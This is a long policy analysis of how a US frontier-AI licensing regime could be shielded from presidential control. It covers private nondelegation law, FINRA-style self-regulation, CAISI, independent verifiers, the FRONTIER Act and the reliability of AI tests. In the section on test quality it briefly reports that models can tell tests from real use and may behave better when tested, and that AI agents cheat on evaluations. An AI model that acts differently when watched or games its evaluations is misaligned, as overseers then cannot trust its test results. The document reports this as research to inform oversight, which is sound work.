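Under the constitutional doctrine of private nondelegation, private bodies may not hold governmental authority without supervision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026).

In the leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a 1935 law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half its miners, set maximum working hours for every mine. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the people making the rules could have interests opposed to those of the competitors they bound. Congress rewrote the law so that boards of producers only proposed minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject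 or change. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers now worked under the commission.

FINRA's predecessor followed the same pattern, and for decades few people worried about the doctrine. *Alpine Securities Corp. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, a 2024 comment in the Harvard Law Review, described the doctrine as dead to both academia and the courts, but suggested that a broker's lawsuit might revive it.

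In 2020 Congress created the private Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority to write rules on doping and track safety under the FTC's supervision. The FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute and could not change the rules itself. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this gave the FTC too little control. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change the rules, and the Sixth Circuit then upheld the law. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the new rulemaking arrangement but objected to the authority's enforcement powers, such as investigating and suing people, because the FTC could not review their use until late in the process. The Eighth Circuit disagreed with that objection.

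The Supreme Court gave some guidance in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service, and a private nonprofit company estimates each quarter how much money it needs. Critics complained that the FCC usually adopted the company's figures. The Court upheld the arrangement six to three because the company only advises the FCC, which makes the final decision. It then vacated the Fifth and Eighth Circuits' horse racing rulings and told those courts to reconsider.

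This helps supporters of an AI body, who can argue that a supervisor need not redo every piece of technical work. But it doesn't settle whether a private body may refuse a license, which is much more coercive than making an estimate. The FCC also controlled the company very tightly. Its chair chooses the company's directors, and copying that arrangement would undermine an effort to insulate a board from the president.

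Alpine Securities, a Utah broker that FINRA wanted to expel, brought the lawsuit that the Harvard comment alluded to. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held, two to one, that expelling Alpine through an expedited process before the SEC had a chance to review the case would probably be unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025). The court let the rest of the proceeding continue. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an op-ed by Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy.

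Under the safest reading of these cases, a private body could draft AI standards, test models and recommend decisions, while a federal agency kept the power to change the standards and to review a refusal before it did serious harm. A developer might argue that even a month's delay is serious harm when competitors release new models every few weeks. The agency would therefore need to decide appeals within days, or let the developer release the model with extra safeguards in the meantime.

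### Would its governors be federal officers?

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president appoints the most senior officers of the United States with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the president, the courts or department heads appoint inferior ones. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA violates the clause because its staff enforce federal law like government officials but weren't appointed as the clause requires. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group that made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. He concludes that a FINRA for AI would be unconstitutional because FINRA itself is.

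FINRA's defenders answer that it is a private organization in a long American tradition. FINRA warned in the Alpine case that the challenge threatened dozens of other self-regulatory bodies, according to Bloomberg Law's *FINRA Defends Self-Regulatory Model as Dating to Founding of US* (2023). The number of bodies at risk may make judges reluctant to follow Morgan, though it doesn't prove that those bodies are lawful.

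The Supreme Court has treated the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a body similar to FINRA, as part of the government. Congress set up the board after the Enron scandal as a nonprofit corporation to police auditors, and had the SEC appoint its five members. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Court contrasted it with private self-regulatory bodies, calling it a "Government-created, Government-appointed entity", and struck down its members' strong protection from dismissal.

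If an AI body's governors come from the industry and choose their own successors, the body looks private, and competitors can invoke *Carter Coal*. If the government picks them to keep the industry from controlling the body, they start to look like federal officers, and the president gains a claim to control their dismissal. Thomas would have the statute name the first independent governors or set up a committee to choose them, with the supervising agency able to veto later candidates. That is a sensible defense against capture, but a challenger could cite the government's role in choosing the governors as evidence that they are federal officers.

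### A supervisor the president can fire

A private body is lawful only if an agency supervises it closely, and since *Slaughter* the president can dismiss the heads of that agency at will. Thomas accepts this and argues that independence would come from the body's board, whose members only the board could remove.

Under securities law, the SEC may remove a FINRA governor, after a hearing, for willfully breaking the law or for failing without reasonable excuse to enforce it. The SEC can also suspend or revoke FINRA's registration. An AI statute modeled on FINRA's would give these powers to officials who could lose their jobs for refusing to use them. Still, a governor is much harder to remove than a commissioner, because removing a governor requires a hearing and legal grounds.

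Suppose the private body's testers get 4 working attacks in 200 attempts, as in the earlier example, and its board refuses the license. The developer appeals to the supervising agency. The president tells the agency's chair to grant the license, and the chair does so. The board could not prevent this, but its refusal would already be in writing, as it would be with a protected laboratory inside the government. The chair would have to explain the reversal to a court if someone with standing sued.

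The private board would help less when the president wanted to stop a model that had passed. The supervising agency could demand a stricter rule, or the commerce secretary could use export controls, as Lutnick did against Fable 5. The president could also pressure the companies. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though no order required it. An industry governor whose employer needs federal contracts or export approvals may be easier to influence than a career civil servant.

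Thomas proposes that the supervisor could change the body's rules only on subjects listed in the statute, would have to invite public comment when it asked for a new rule, and would have to justify its changes in terms a court could review. Those limits would make political interference slower and more visible. But Congress can't restrict the supervisor very much, since the Fifth Circuit struck down the first version of the horse racing law because the FTC lacked the power to rewrite the racing rules.

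Kevin Frazier, a law professor writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks this tension undermines the whole idea. His *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026) traces how the government took over securities self-regulation. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government held its power in reserve. When self-regulation fell short, Congress gave the SEC much more power in 1975, including approval of more rules and wider review of disciplinary cases. The SEC also pressured the exchanges informally. Frazier concludes that the supervision needed to make a private regulator lawful brings back the delays and procedures that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Supervision brings back political control in much the same way, since every approval and appeal gives the supervisor, and so the president, another chance to intervene.

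Frazier would split the job among several private evaluators. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and one for biological risks to the health department, with CAISI setting a common minimum standard. They would test models and develop methods, while a federal agency made or promptly reviewed any decision to block a release. This arrangement is easier to defend constitutionally because the private bodies would hold little coercive power. It does much less to insulate licensing from political control, because the president can dismiss the heads of those agencies too, and a general-purpose model that is good at both hacking and biology would have to satisfy two or more of them. Frazier also warns that developers might shop for the most lenient evaluator.

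### FINRA's record and the risk of capture

Self-regulation in the securities industry has a mixed history. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that Nasdaq dealers hardly ever quoted popular stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the dealers' profit margins wide. Two years later the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, which ran Nasdaq and had those dealers as members, had failed to police them. It then had to give outsiders at least half the seats on its board.

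More outsiders didn't prevent later failures. A 2009 review commissioned by FINRA found that at least five sources had told FINRA's predecessor between 2003 and 2005 that Allen Stanford's certificates of deposit might be a fraud. His $7 billion scheme didn't collapse until 2009. But the SEC had missed it too, so this is poor evidence that a government agency would have done better.

Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that 44% of those who lost their jobs over it had another job in the industry within a year. The count was possible because FINRA makes its database public, so FINRA deserves some credit for transparency even if its discipline looks soft.

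FINRA is now revising its rulebook in a project called FINRA Forward. At a House hearing in March 2026, a prominent investor advocate called the project a "path towards securities industry appeasement", according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026). The witnesses generally wanted FINRA to stay independent but thought the SEC should supervise it more closely. The same approach would be reasonable for an AI body if its supervisor were less exposed to presidential control than the SEC is.

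Capture could be worse in AI because there are so few firms. No single broker matters much to FINRA, but an AI body might begin with only a handful of developers. If one of them threatened to stop cooperating, the body would risk losing much of its expertise and perhaps much of its income. Everyone on its technical committees would know whose model they were judging, and many would have worked for that company or hope to.

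Thomas tries to loosen the financial tie to developers by charging the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The statute would set upper and lower limits on the charge. This is better than relying on developers' fees, but it only partly separates the funding from the developers, because Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models, and Amazon sells it and owns a large stake in Anthropic.

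His plan for the board has a similar weakness. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, but each independent candidate would need the support of a majority of the industry governors. Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects, but the rule would also let developers block anyone they expected to be strict.

The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, describes a subtler problem called "composition drift". Public governors keep their majority on paper, but their conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities. For example, a former official who joins an AI investment fund might still meet a formal test of independence. FINRA's 12-to-10 public majority does not prevent this drift.

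The body could also shut out new competitors. Hassabis would let it choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model, and so which companies must submit to review. Established developers could set the threshold low enough to burden a promising startup, or write testing requirements that only a company with hundreds of safety staff could meet. Thomas would have the supervisor decide which models are covered, starting with those trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations. He also wants startups that build new frontier models to be members, so that they have a say in the rules.

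Competitors shouldn't vote on each other's licenses. In 2016 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a law that let Amtrak help write binding standards for the freight railroads it competes with for track time, because Congress may not give a self-interested company regulatory power over its competitors. A board on which Google's representative helped decide whether Anthropic could release a model would invite the same challenge. Independent governors could make these decisions instead, and industry governors could be limited to commenting on general standards.

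Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, thinks supporters have drawn the wrong lesson from finance. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, written for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, accepts that a self-regulatory body could be one part of AI regulation but warns against a system that locks in a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. His colleague Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, is more hostile. She argues that AI companies are using alarm about their own technology to seek more freedom to regulate themselves, and she wants workers and civil society involved in public oversight.

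Supporters reply that companies already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying, and that a self-regulatory body would move that influence into a formal process that includes the government and outsiders. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a post about Thomas's April article, makes this argument. Thomas adds that developers would want the body to scrutinize their rivals. He may be right about enforcing rules that burden some companies more than others. But all the developers could agree on a lenient standard, and then no rival would have a reason to complain.

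The supervising agency should catch that, but it may lack the knowledge to. *Double Deference in Administrative Law*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, examines self-regulatory organizations, which answer to an agency but hold significant power themselves. The title refers to a court deferring to an agency that has deferred to the industry's own body. If CAISI had ten testers and the private body had two hundred, the agency would probably defer most of the time, and a judge might then uphold a standard that nobody outside the industry had examined closely.

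### Expertise, pay and speed

Thomas estimates that skilled AI engineers cost about $1 million a year. Congress does not let civil servants earn that much, but a private body could pay it. Thomas concedes that in theory Congress could give an ordinary agency higher salaries, industry funding and faster procedures, but he points out that it has never combined these for a direct regulator, while it has done so repeatedly for self-regulatory organizations. This is a good practical argument for having a private body test models, but that body could employ excellent testers without having the power to refuse a license.

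High pay could also make testers less tempted to please a future employer, though probably not by much, because a tester earning $1 million at the private body could still hope for company shares worth far more. Thomas would have permanent staff do most of the work and borrow employees from the developers for the committees that draft rules. The borrowed employees would know the latest methods, but they would return to companies subject to those rules.

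Self-regulation can be slow. A binding FINRA rule has to go through the SEC, and a disputed one can take most of a year, which is longer than many frontier models stay at the frontier. An AI body would be quicker if the statute let it update its test questions and methods without approval, as long as the level of risk that fails a model stayed the same. That distinction would be hard to maintain, because a harder test can fail a model that would have passed the old one. Hoefer would keep sovereign decisions with a federal agency and have the arrangement expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, so that lawmakers could check whether it had become a cartel for the largest developers.

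### Problems that brokers don't pose

The Council on Foreign Relations article lists five unresolved questions about any such body, including its independence, which covers composition drift. The article's three contributors include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute, so they know the agencies that would have to cooperate.

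Unlike FINRA's inspectors, an AI evaluator might discover state secrets, such as a model's ability to disable a power network. The body would also be a prime target for foreign spies because it would have early access to every leading developer's models. If intelligence agencies controlled its findings, the public could not judge them, and the body might become an arm of the intelligence services without their usual safeguards. If it did not work with those agencies, it might leave dangerous abilities unexamined. Either choice affects insulation, because classification gives the executive branch a reason to decide which results outsiders may see.

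Developers currently decide, release by release, whether outsiders may test their models, usually under a confidentiality agreement. A voluntary body would have to accept whatever access they offered and would have little leverage to demand more. Compulsory access would solve this, but a private body that forces a company to hand over an unreleased model is using government power, so an agency would have to back the demand.

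The contributors also doubt that the body would be accepted as legitimate. Allies such as Britain and South Korea may be reluctant to follow standards from a body that American companies fund. At home, people who worry about jobs or privacy may not trust an evaluator that tests only for the dangers that companies and security agencies fear. Hassabis hopes the body he proposes would become the starting point for international standards, but that would be harder if foreign governments saw it as a tool of its members.

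The hardest question is how to measure AI models. Models eventually score so close to the top of a test that it no longer distinguishes them, results often come without an estimate of uncertainty, and a developer can change a model after it has passed. A FINRA examiner can compare a broker's accounts with a written rule, but an AI examiner often has to invent the test and then argue about what the score means. That gives a member company or a president much more room to influence the result.

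To limit the companies' influence, the Council on Foreign Relations contributors would separate three jobs that Hassabis puts in one body: defining "safe" and "tested", providing shared testing equipment, and evaluation. Money from outside the AI industry would pay for the definitions. The companies would pay for the equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks. This would keep developers from funding the standards they had to meet, but it wouldn't protect the final licensing decision from the president.

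## Can outside standards and testing keep the technical findings independent?

Congress could also leave the licensing decision with officials the president can dismiss but have outsiders write the tests, run them and publish the results. The agency would then have to decide with the results already public.

Within days of *Slaughter*, Andrew Freedman argued in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* that AI governance consists of two jobs that people treat as one: measuring how dangerous models are and deciding what to do about it. In his view, the protection of commissioners was always partly an illusion, because a commissioner who defied a president still faced other consequences. "Insulate the facts instead," he writes. Under his proposal, CAISI would validate tests and set measurement standards, and a market of independent verification organizations (IVOs)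 would grow around it. These accredited private bodies would test models or audit developers but would not grant or refuse permission. An IVO that lost its independence would lose its accreditation. Congress, the states and the public could all use the same findings, so an administration could not suppress an unwelcome one by ignoring it.

Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, so he has a stake in the answer. But his division of labor avoids much of the constitutional trouble, because a body that only measures does not execute the law, and the private nondelegation doctrine is mainly a problem for private bodies that bind other people.

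Wilf-Townsend makes a more cautious argument for third-party auditors. He thinks complete independence from the government is neither possible nor desirable, since someone accountable has to be in charge. Outside auditors would offer a partial buffer. Politicians would deal with them occasionally, when a license or contract came up for review, instead of giving them daily orders, and could not abruptly fire their leaders. The auditors could also tell the public whether the government's claims about a model were plausible, which nobody independent could do when Commerce Secretary Lutnick stopped Fable 5. He adds that a badly built system of private auditors could easily be worse than a well-structured public agency.

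### CAISI under the Commerce Secretary

CAISI is the obvious starting point for Freedman's plan, but it is currently poorly insulated. No statute creates it. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, and serves as the industry's main contact for testing because Lutnick designated it. By late October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its work as voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, assessments of foreign models, and help with voluntary standards. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed voluntary testing agreements with it, according to NIST's *CAISI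 Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Fall resigned, while Khanna (2026), a letter from Democratic Representative Ro Khanna to the Commerce Department, cites public reports that the White House ousted him too. The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office as well. Some people think this could bring the center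 more money and attention. It could use the money, since its allocation of $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

CAISI has also largely stopped publishing. In June, officials told it to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the president's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the story, so the pause was not total. Republicans and Democrats both complained. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, pointing out that its reports on security holes in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped businesses avoid them (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

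The Fable 5 affair shows the problem with unpublished evaluations. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress that CAISI had evaluated the risk. Transformer reports that Fall was briefed on the model's technical abilities and that his office seems to have tested it days before the ban, but that the tests had little influence on a decision that presidential advisers and business leaders were fighting over. Both accounts could be partly true. If CAISI had published its evaluation, outsiders could at least compare it with what Lutnick did.

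The June executive order also gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the central technical judgment of which models count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, has only a consulting role.

A bill to put the center into law passed the House Science Committee unanimously in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that it would authorize $20 million a year, and that its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and offered, then withdrew, a $100 million amendment. A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but this one would do little for its independence. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the Commerce Secretary appoints the director, who "may" publish evaluations but need not. The law would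 expire after five years.

The bill also has a clause that a licensing law would have to repeal. It would bar any government from using information that a developer gives the center to regulate that developer's related activities. The clause makes sense for a voluntary program, because companies will not volunteer evidence against themselves. But if it covers results from a model that a developer lent for testing, the country's best-placed testers could not supply the evidence for a license.

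### Standards that an agency borrows

Agencies often take technical rules from outside the government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires reactor builders to follow particular editions of a code that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers has maintained since the 1910s, with rules on matters such as how thick the wall of a pressure vessel must be. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. The code is only advice until an agency adopts it, and then it binds like any other regulation. Since 1995, Congress has told agencies to use such standards instead of their own where practical.

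An agency could immediately adopt existing AI standards, but they cover how organizations manage risk rather than how to test models. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance on identifying and handling risks. ISO/IEC 42001, published the same year by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets out the policies, responsibilities and reviews a company should have in place. A developer could comply with both and still release a model that writes working cyberattacks on power companies. Neither specifies how many times testers should try to elicit such attacks or how skilled the testers should be.

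A better standard would help insulate the findings, because the president cannot dismiss an ISO committee, and a director who departed from a published method would have to do so visibly. But the agency would still choose whether to adopt the standard. Federal rules allow it to adopt only a named edition, so every update needs a new regulation, and new regulations go through White House review. Congress could let future editions take effect automatically, but a private committee would then be writing law, which is close to what the Supreme Court condemned in *Carter Coal*.

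NIST works faster than ISO, whose standards commonly take about three years, but it is much closer to the president. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from its risk framework, so a change of government was enough to put the text up for revision. ISO is further from the president but relies on companies for much of the labor on its committees, because they have the experts and can afford to send them to meetings for years.

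Standardizing how testers report seems more promising than standardizing how much risk is acceptable. A short standard could require every report to state which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts they made, how many hours and what expertise went into each, and how uncertain the result is. Such a standard would go out of date slowly and leave value judgments to politicians. It would also make it harder for a director to treat 4 working attacks in 200 attempts as a pass in one case and a fail in the next.

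### Verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act

The most developed American plan for IVOs is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill is still in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in January. It would not create licenses for models, but it would have outsiders produce the evidence and the government make the decision.

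The bill requires two layers of outside checking, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of recent spending on AI development must have an annual audit of whether they followed their own published safety framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of such spending must also retain an IVO to assess whether the framework is good enough. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who decides whether to restrict the model.

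Freedman's organization, Fathom, praised the bill for holding developers and verifiers to one public standard. But that standard requires an IVO to judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk far enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This is a question about values, and Freedman wants to leave such questions to elected officials. Two honest IVOs could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether faster drug research is worth a slightly higher chance of an epidemic. It would be cleaner for Congress or the agency to set the limit on risk and for the IVO to determine only whether the model exceeds it.

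The bill also leaves the White House a way to influence the verifiers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce, whom the secretary appoints, would license and oversee them. Fathom counts the power to revoke a license among the bill's strengths. That power is useful when a verifier has been careless, but it also threatens a verifier that has found fault with a company the president favors. Wilf-Townsend suggests longer terms and a formal process before termination, which would help here.

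The president has more direct power over private testers that do classified work, because he controls security clearances. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. He also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked. An IVO that uses classified benchmarks to test models' cyberattack capabilities could lose its business if the president suspended its clearances.

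The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. It argues that because the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The centers already have secure buildings and government contracts, and those contracts restrict outside work, so the centers would not depend on developers' money. But they do depend on the Defense Department's money, so they would offer better protection against the industry than against the president.

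### Who chooses and pays the tester?

The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to choose and pay a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half, picked at random, stayed in the old system. For the rest, the experimenters assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for being accurate.

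Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors often reported readings just below the limit. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit, and the factories then cut their emissions, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones. The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show whether the lottery or the repeat measurements had more effect. It does show that auditors in the same state can produce false or reasonably accurate data depending on who hires them.

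Credit ratings are a larger but messier case. Until about 1970, investors paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) to judge how likely a borrower was to repay. The agencies then began charging the borrowers instead. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. After Moody's had switched but before S&P did in 1974, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. The difference disappeared once S&P also charged borrowers.

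By the 2000s banks were selling bundles of home loans that were hard to sell without a top rating, partly because regulations let banks and other institutions hold top-rated securities on easier terms. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. According to the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, so fees were only part of the explanation. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to this type of security, but the final law required only a study of the idea, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board.

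Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a company's own staff do the checking. Since the 2000s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let large manufacturers select employees to carry out much of its certification work. Boeing added software to the MAX that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor, and made the software more powerful late in development. Many of the FAA engineers who should have reviewed that change did not know about it. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A House committee's investigation (2020) found a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did certification work reported perceiving undue pressure. Congress has since required the FAA to approve these employees individually. Delegation is hard to avoid because the people who understand a new aircraft best are mostly the ones who built it, and the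 same is true of frontier AI.

We can draw four rules for testing AI models from these cases. The most important is random assignment. If a lottery matches testers with developers, a developer cannot shop for a lenient tester and the Commerce Secretary cannot pick a hostile one. Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer instead retains its own auditor and IVO. But a lottery needs enough qualified testers, and at first there may be only a few, some of whom will have conflicts of interest with particular developers.

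Testers' fees should be paid from a pool, under a formula set in the statute. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) forbids financial ties between a developer and its compliance auditor, and fees that depend on the result. But the auditor will still want to be hired again the next year, as Gujarat's auditors probably did. A fixed formula would also stop an official from cutting off money to a tester whose findings were unwelcome.

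Somebody should repeat a sample of the tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. CAISI could do it if it had the staff. In AI, however, two honest tests of the same model can differ by chance. Suppose an IVO gets 4 working attacks in 200 attempts and the true rate is 2%. An equally skilled and honest laboratory making another 200 attempts will get between one and eight about 96% of the time, so a back-check that produced seven would not show that the IVO had cheated. Forty would be too many to explain by chance, but the second team might just be better at attacking models.

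Finally, testers need guaranteed access, including to late changes, which the FAA's engineers lacked. The FRONTIER Act handles this well. It gives compliance auditors timely access to the materials, staff and systems they reasonably need, and it gives IVOs access to unredacted records at any time. Developers could still insist that auditors read documents on the premises and limit their note-taking, which is reasonable for protecting trade secrets but makes calculations harder to check.

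All this evidence is about testers under pressure from industry. In Gujarat, the regulator took part in the experiment and wanted true numbers. There is no comparable experiment on what happens to auditors when the government itself wants a particular answer.

### Are the tests good enough?

AI testing is still some way from being as repeatable as measuring smokestack emissions. In October 2026, the company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. Its 600 chemistry questions could serve good or bad purposes, and it is meant to measure how much help a model gives a novice. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best were right about 67% of the time. The models' assessments of how serious a question was often differed from experts', and the models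 mostly answered even when they had recognized the danger.

This work is useful, but a licensing agency would struggle to act on a score of 67%. The score measures how well a model answers questions, and it takes a further argument to show whether an amateur could make a nerve agent with the model's help. The first benchmark came about 20 months after the partnership began in February 2025, and developers replaced their leading models several times in that period. Scale is also an awkward example of an independent tester, because Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of it in June 2025. Scale says that the government must analyze the results and make the policy decisions.

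DualChem's questions are secret because models learn from material on the internet, and once a test has circulated widely, a high score may only mean that the model has seen it before. NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation platform also relies on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But secrecy weakens a test's technical credibility because outsiders cannot check the quality of the questions. One remedy is to publish questions once they are retired and let a second body confidentially examine those still in use.

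Two papers from 2025 point to deeper problems. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. That is embarrassing, but testers could fix it quickly. Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones, and the best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people. This problem is harder to fix, and it matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than afterwards. CAISI's research blog has also discussed AI agents that cheat on their evaluations.

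Testers are most convincing when they find something. If they get a model to write an attack that works, anyone with the model and the method can confirm it without a theory of measurement. If they find nothing, the model may be safe, or they may have run out of time or ideas. Britain's AI Security Institute is good at finding vulnerabilities. Transformer notes that the developers' own reports on GPT-5.6 and on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several that it found and none from CAISI.

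This imbalance limits how much insulated testing can do against a president. An IVO's report of a working attack would make it embarrassing to approve a model, but a report that it found no attack would do little to stop a president from blocking one, since an official can always say that a foreign intelligence service would have tried harder. In the Fable 5 case, the dispute was about what a demonstrated jailbreak meant. Better testing by someone other than Anthropic could have helped by showing whether other models were equally vulnerable, as Anthropic later reported.

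### Findings that nobody has to obey

A reader's comment under Freedman's essay puts the main objection well, asking "what makes an administration honor a measurement it dislikes." The Commerce Department stopped two models over a single reported jailbreak and would not have waited for IVOs to reach a consensus. Auditors in other fields are backed by law and liability, while Freedman relies on earned reputation.

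If the measurement is only advice, nothing forces a regulator to follow it. Two federal bodies have worked under that condition for decades. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It can subpoena evidence, but it cannot force an airline or a regulator to act on its findings. Congress separated it completely from the Transportation Department in 1974 so that it would be free to criticize the FAA. It publishes its reports, and by law the transportation secretary must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. The NTSB says that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. That figure overstates its influence a little, because investigators have some reason to recommend changes that people will accept, but regulators clearly find it uncomfortable to refuse without an explanation.

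An AI equivalent of the NTSB would investigate serious incidents, and perhaps contested decisions such as the Fable 5 ban, and the licensing agency would have to reply to its reports. Its investigations would come too late to prevent a bad decision, but they could make the next one harder to defend. Its members would not be safe from dismissal, though. In May 2025 Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress has a better constitutional argument for protecting members of such a body from removal than for protecting FTC commissioners, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

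The president does not control the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove him, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for specified causes. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the comptroller general dictate budget cuts, because an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law. The GAO could therefore report on AI tests but not use them to grant or refuse licenses, and it might not be able to run the lottery that assigns testers.

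The FRONTIER Act would have the GAO report each year on whether IVOs were still independent of the AI industry. Congress could also have it report on their independence from the Commerce Department. The GAO already takes requests from congressional committees and has a right to most agency records, so a committee could ask it, without a new law, to find out what CAISI concluded about Fable 5 and when Lutnick learned of it. But the GAO employs few people who could test a frontier model themselves, and it depends on Congress for its money. House appropriators proposed cutting its budget by nearly half in 2025, though the final law kept it level.

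Outside testing bodies are only useful if they can publish their findings. In August five Democratic senators complained about the administration's opaque standards for judging whether a model threatens national security (Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)), and they had no report to compare with the decisions. Some results should stay secret because they would help attackers. But the testers could publish the number of attempts and successes, the model version and their conclusion without revealing how to carry out an attack. If the statute set a publication date, say two weeks after testing ended, an official would have to break the law to withhold a result.

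## What can Congress fix in the licensing statute itself?

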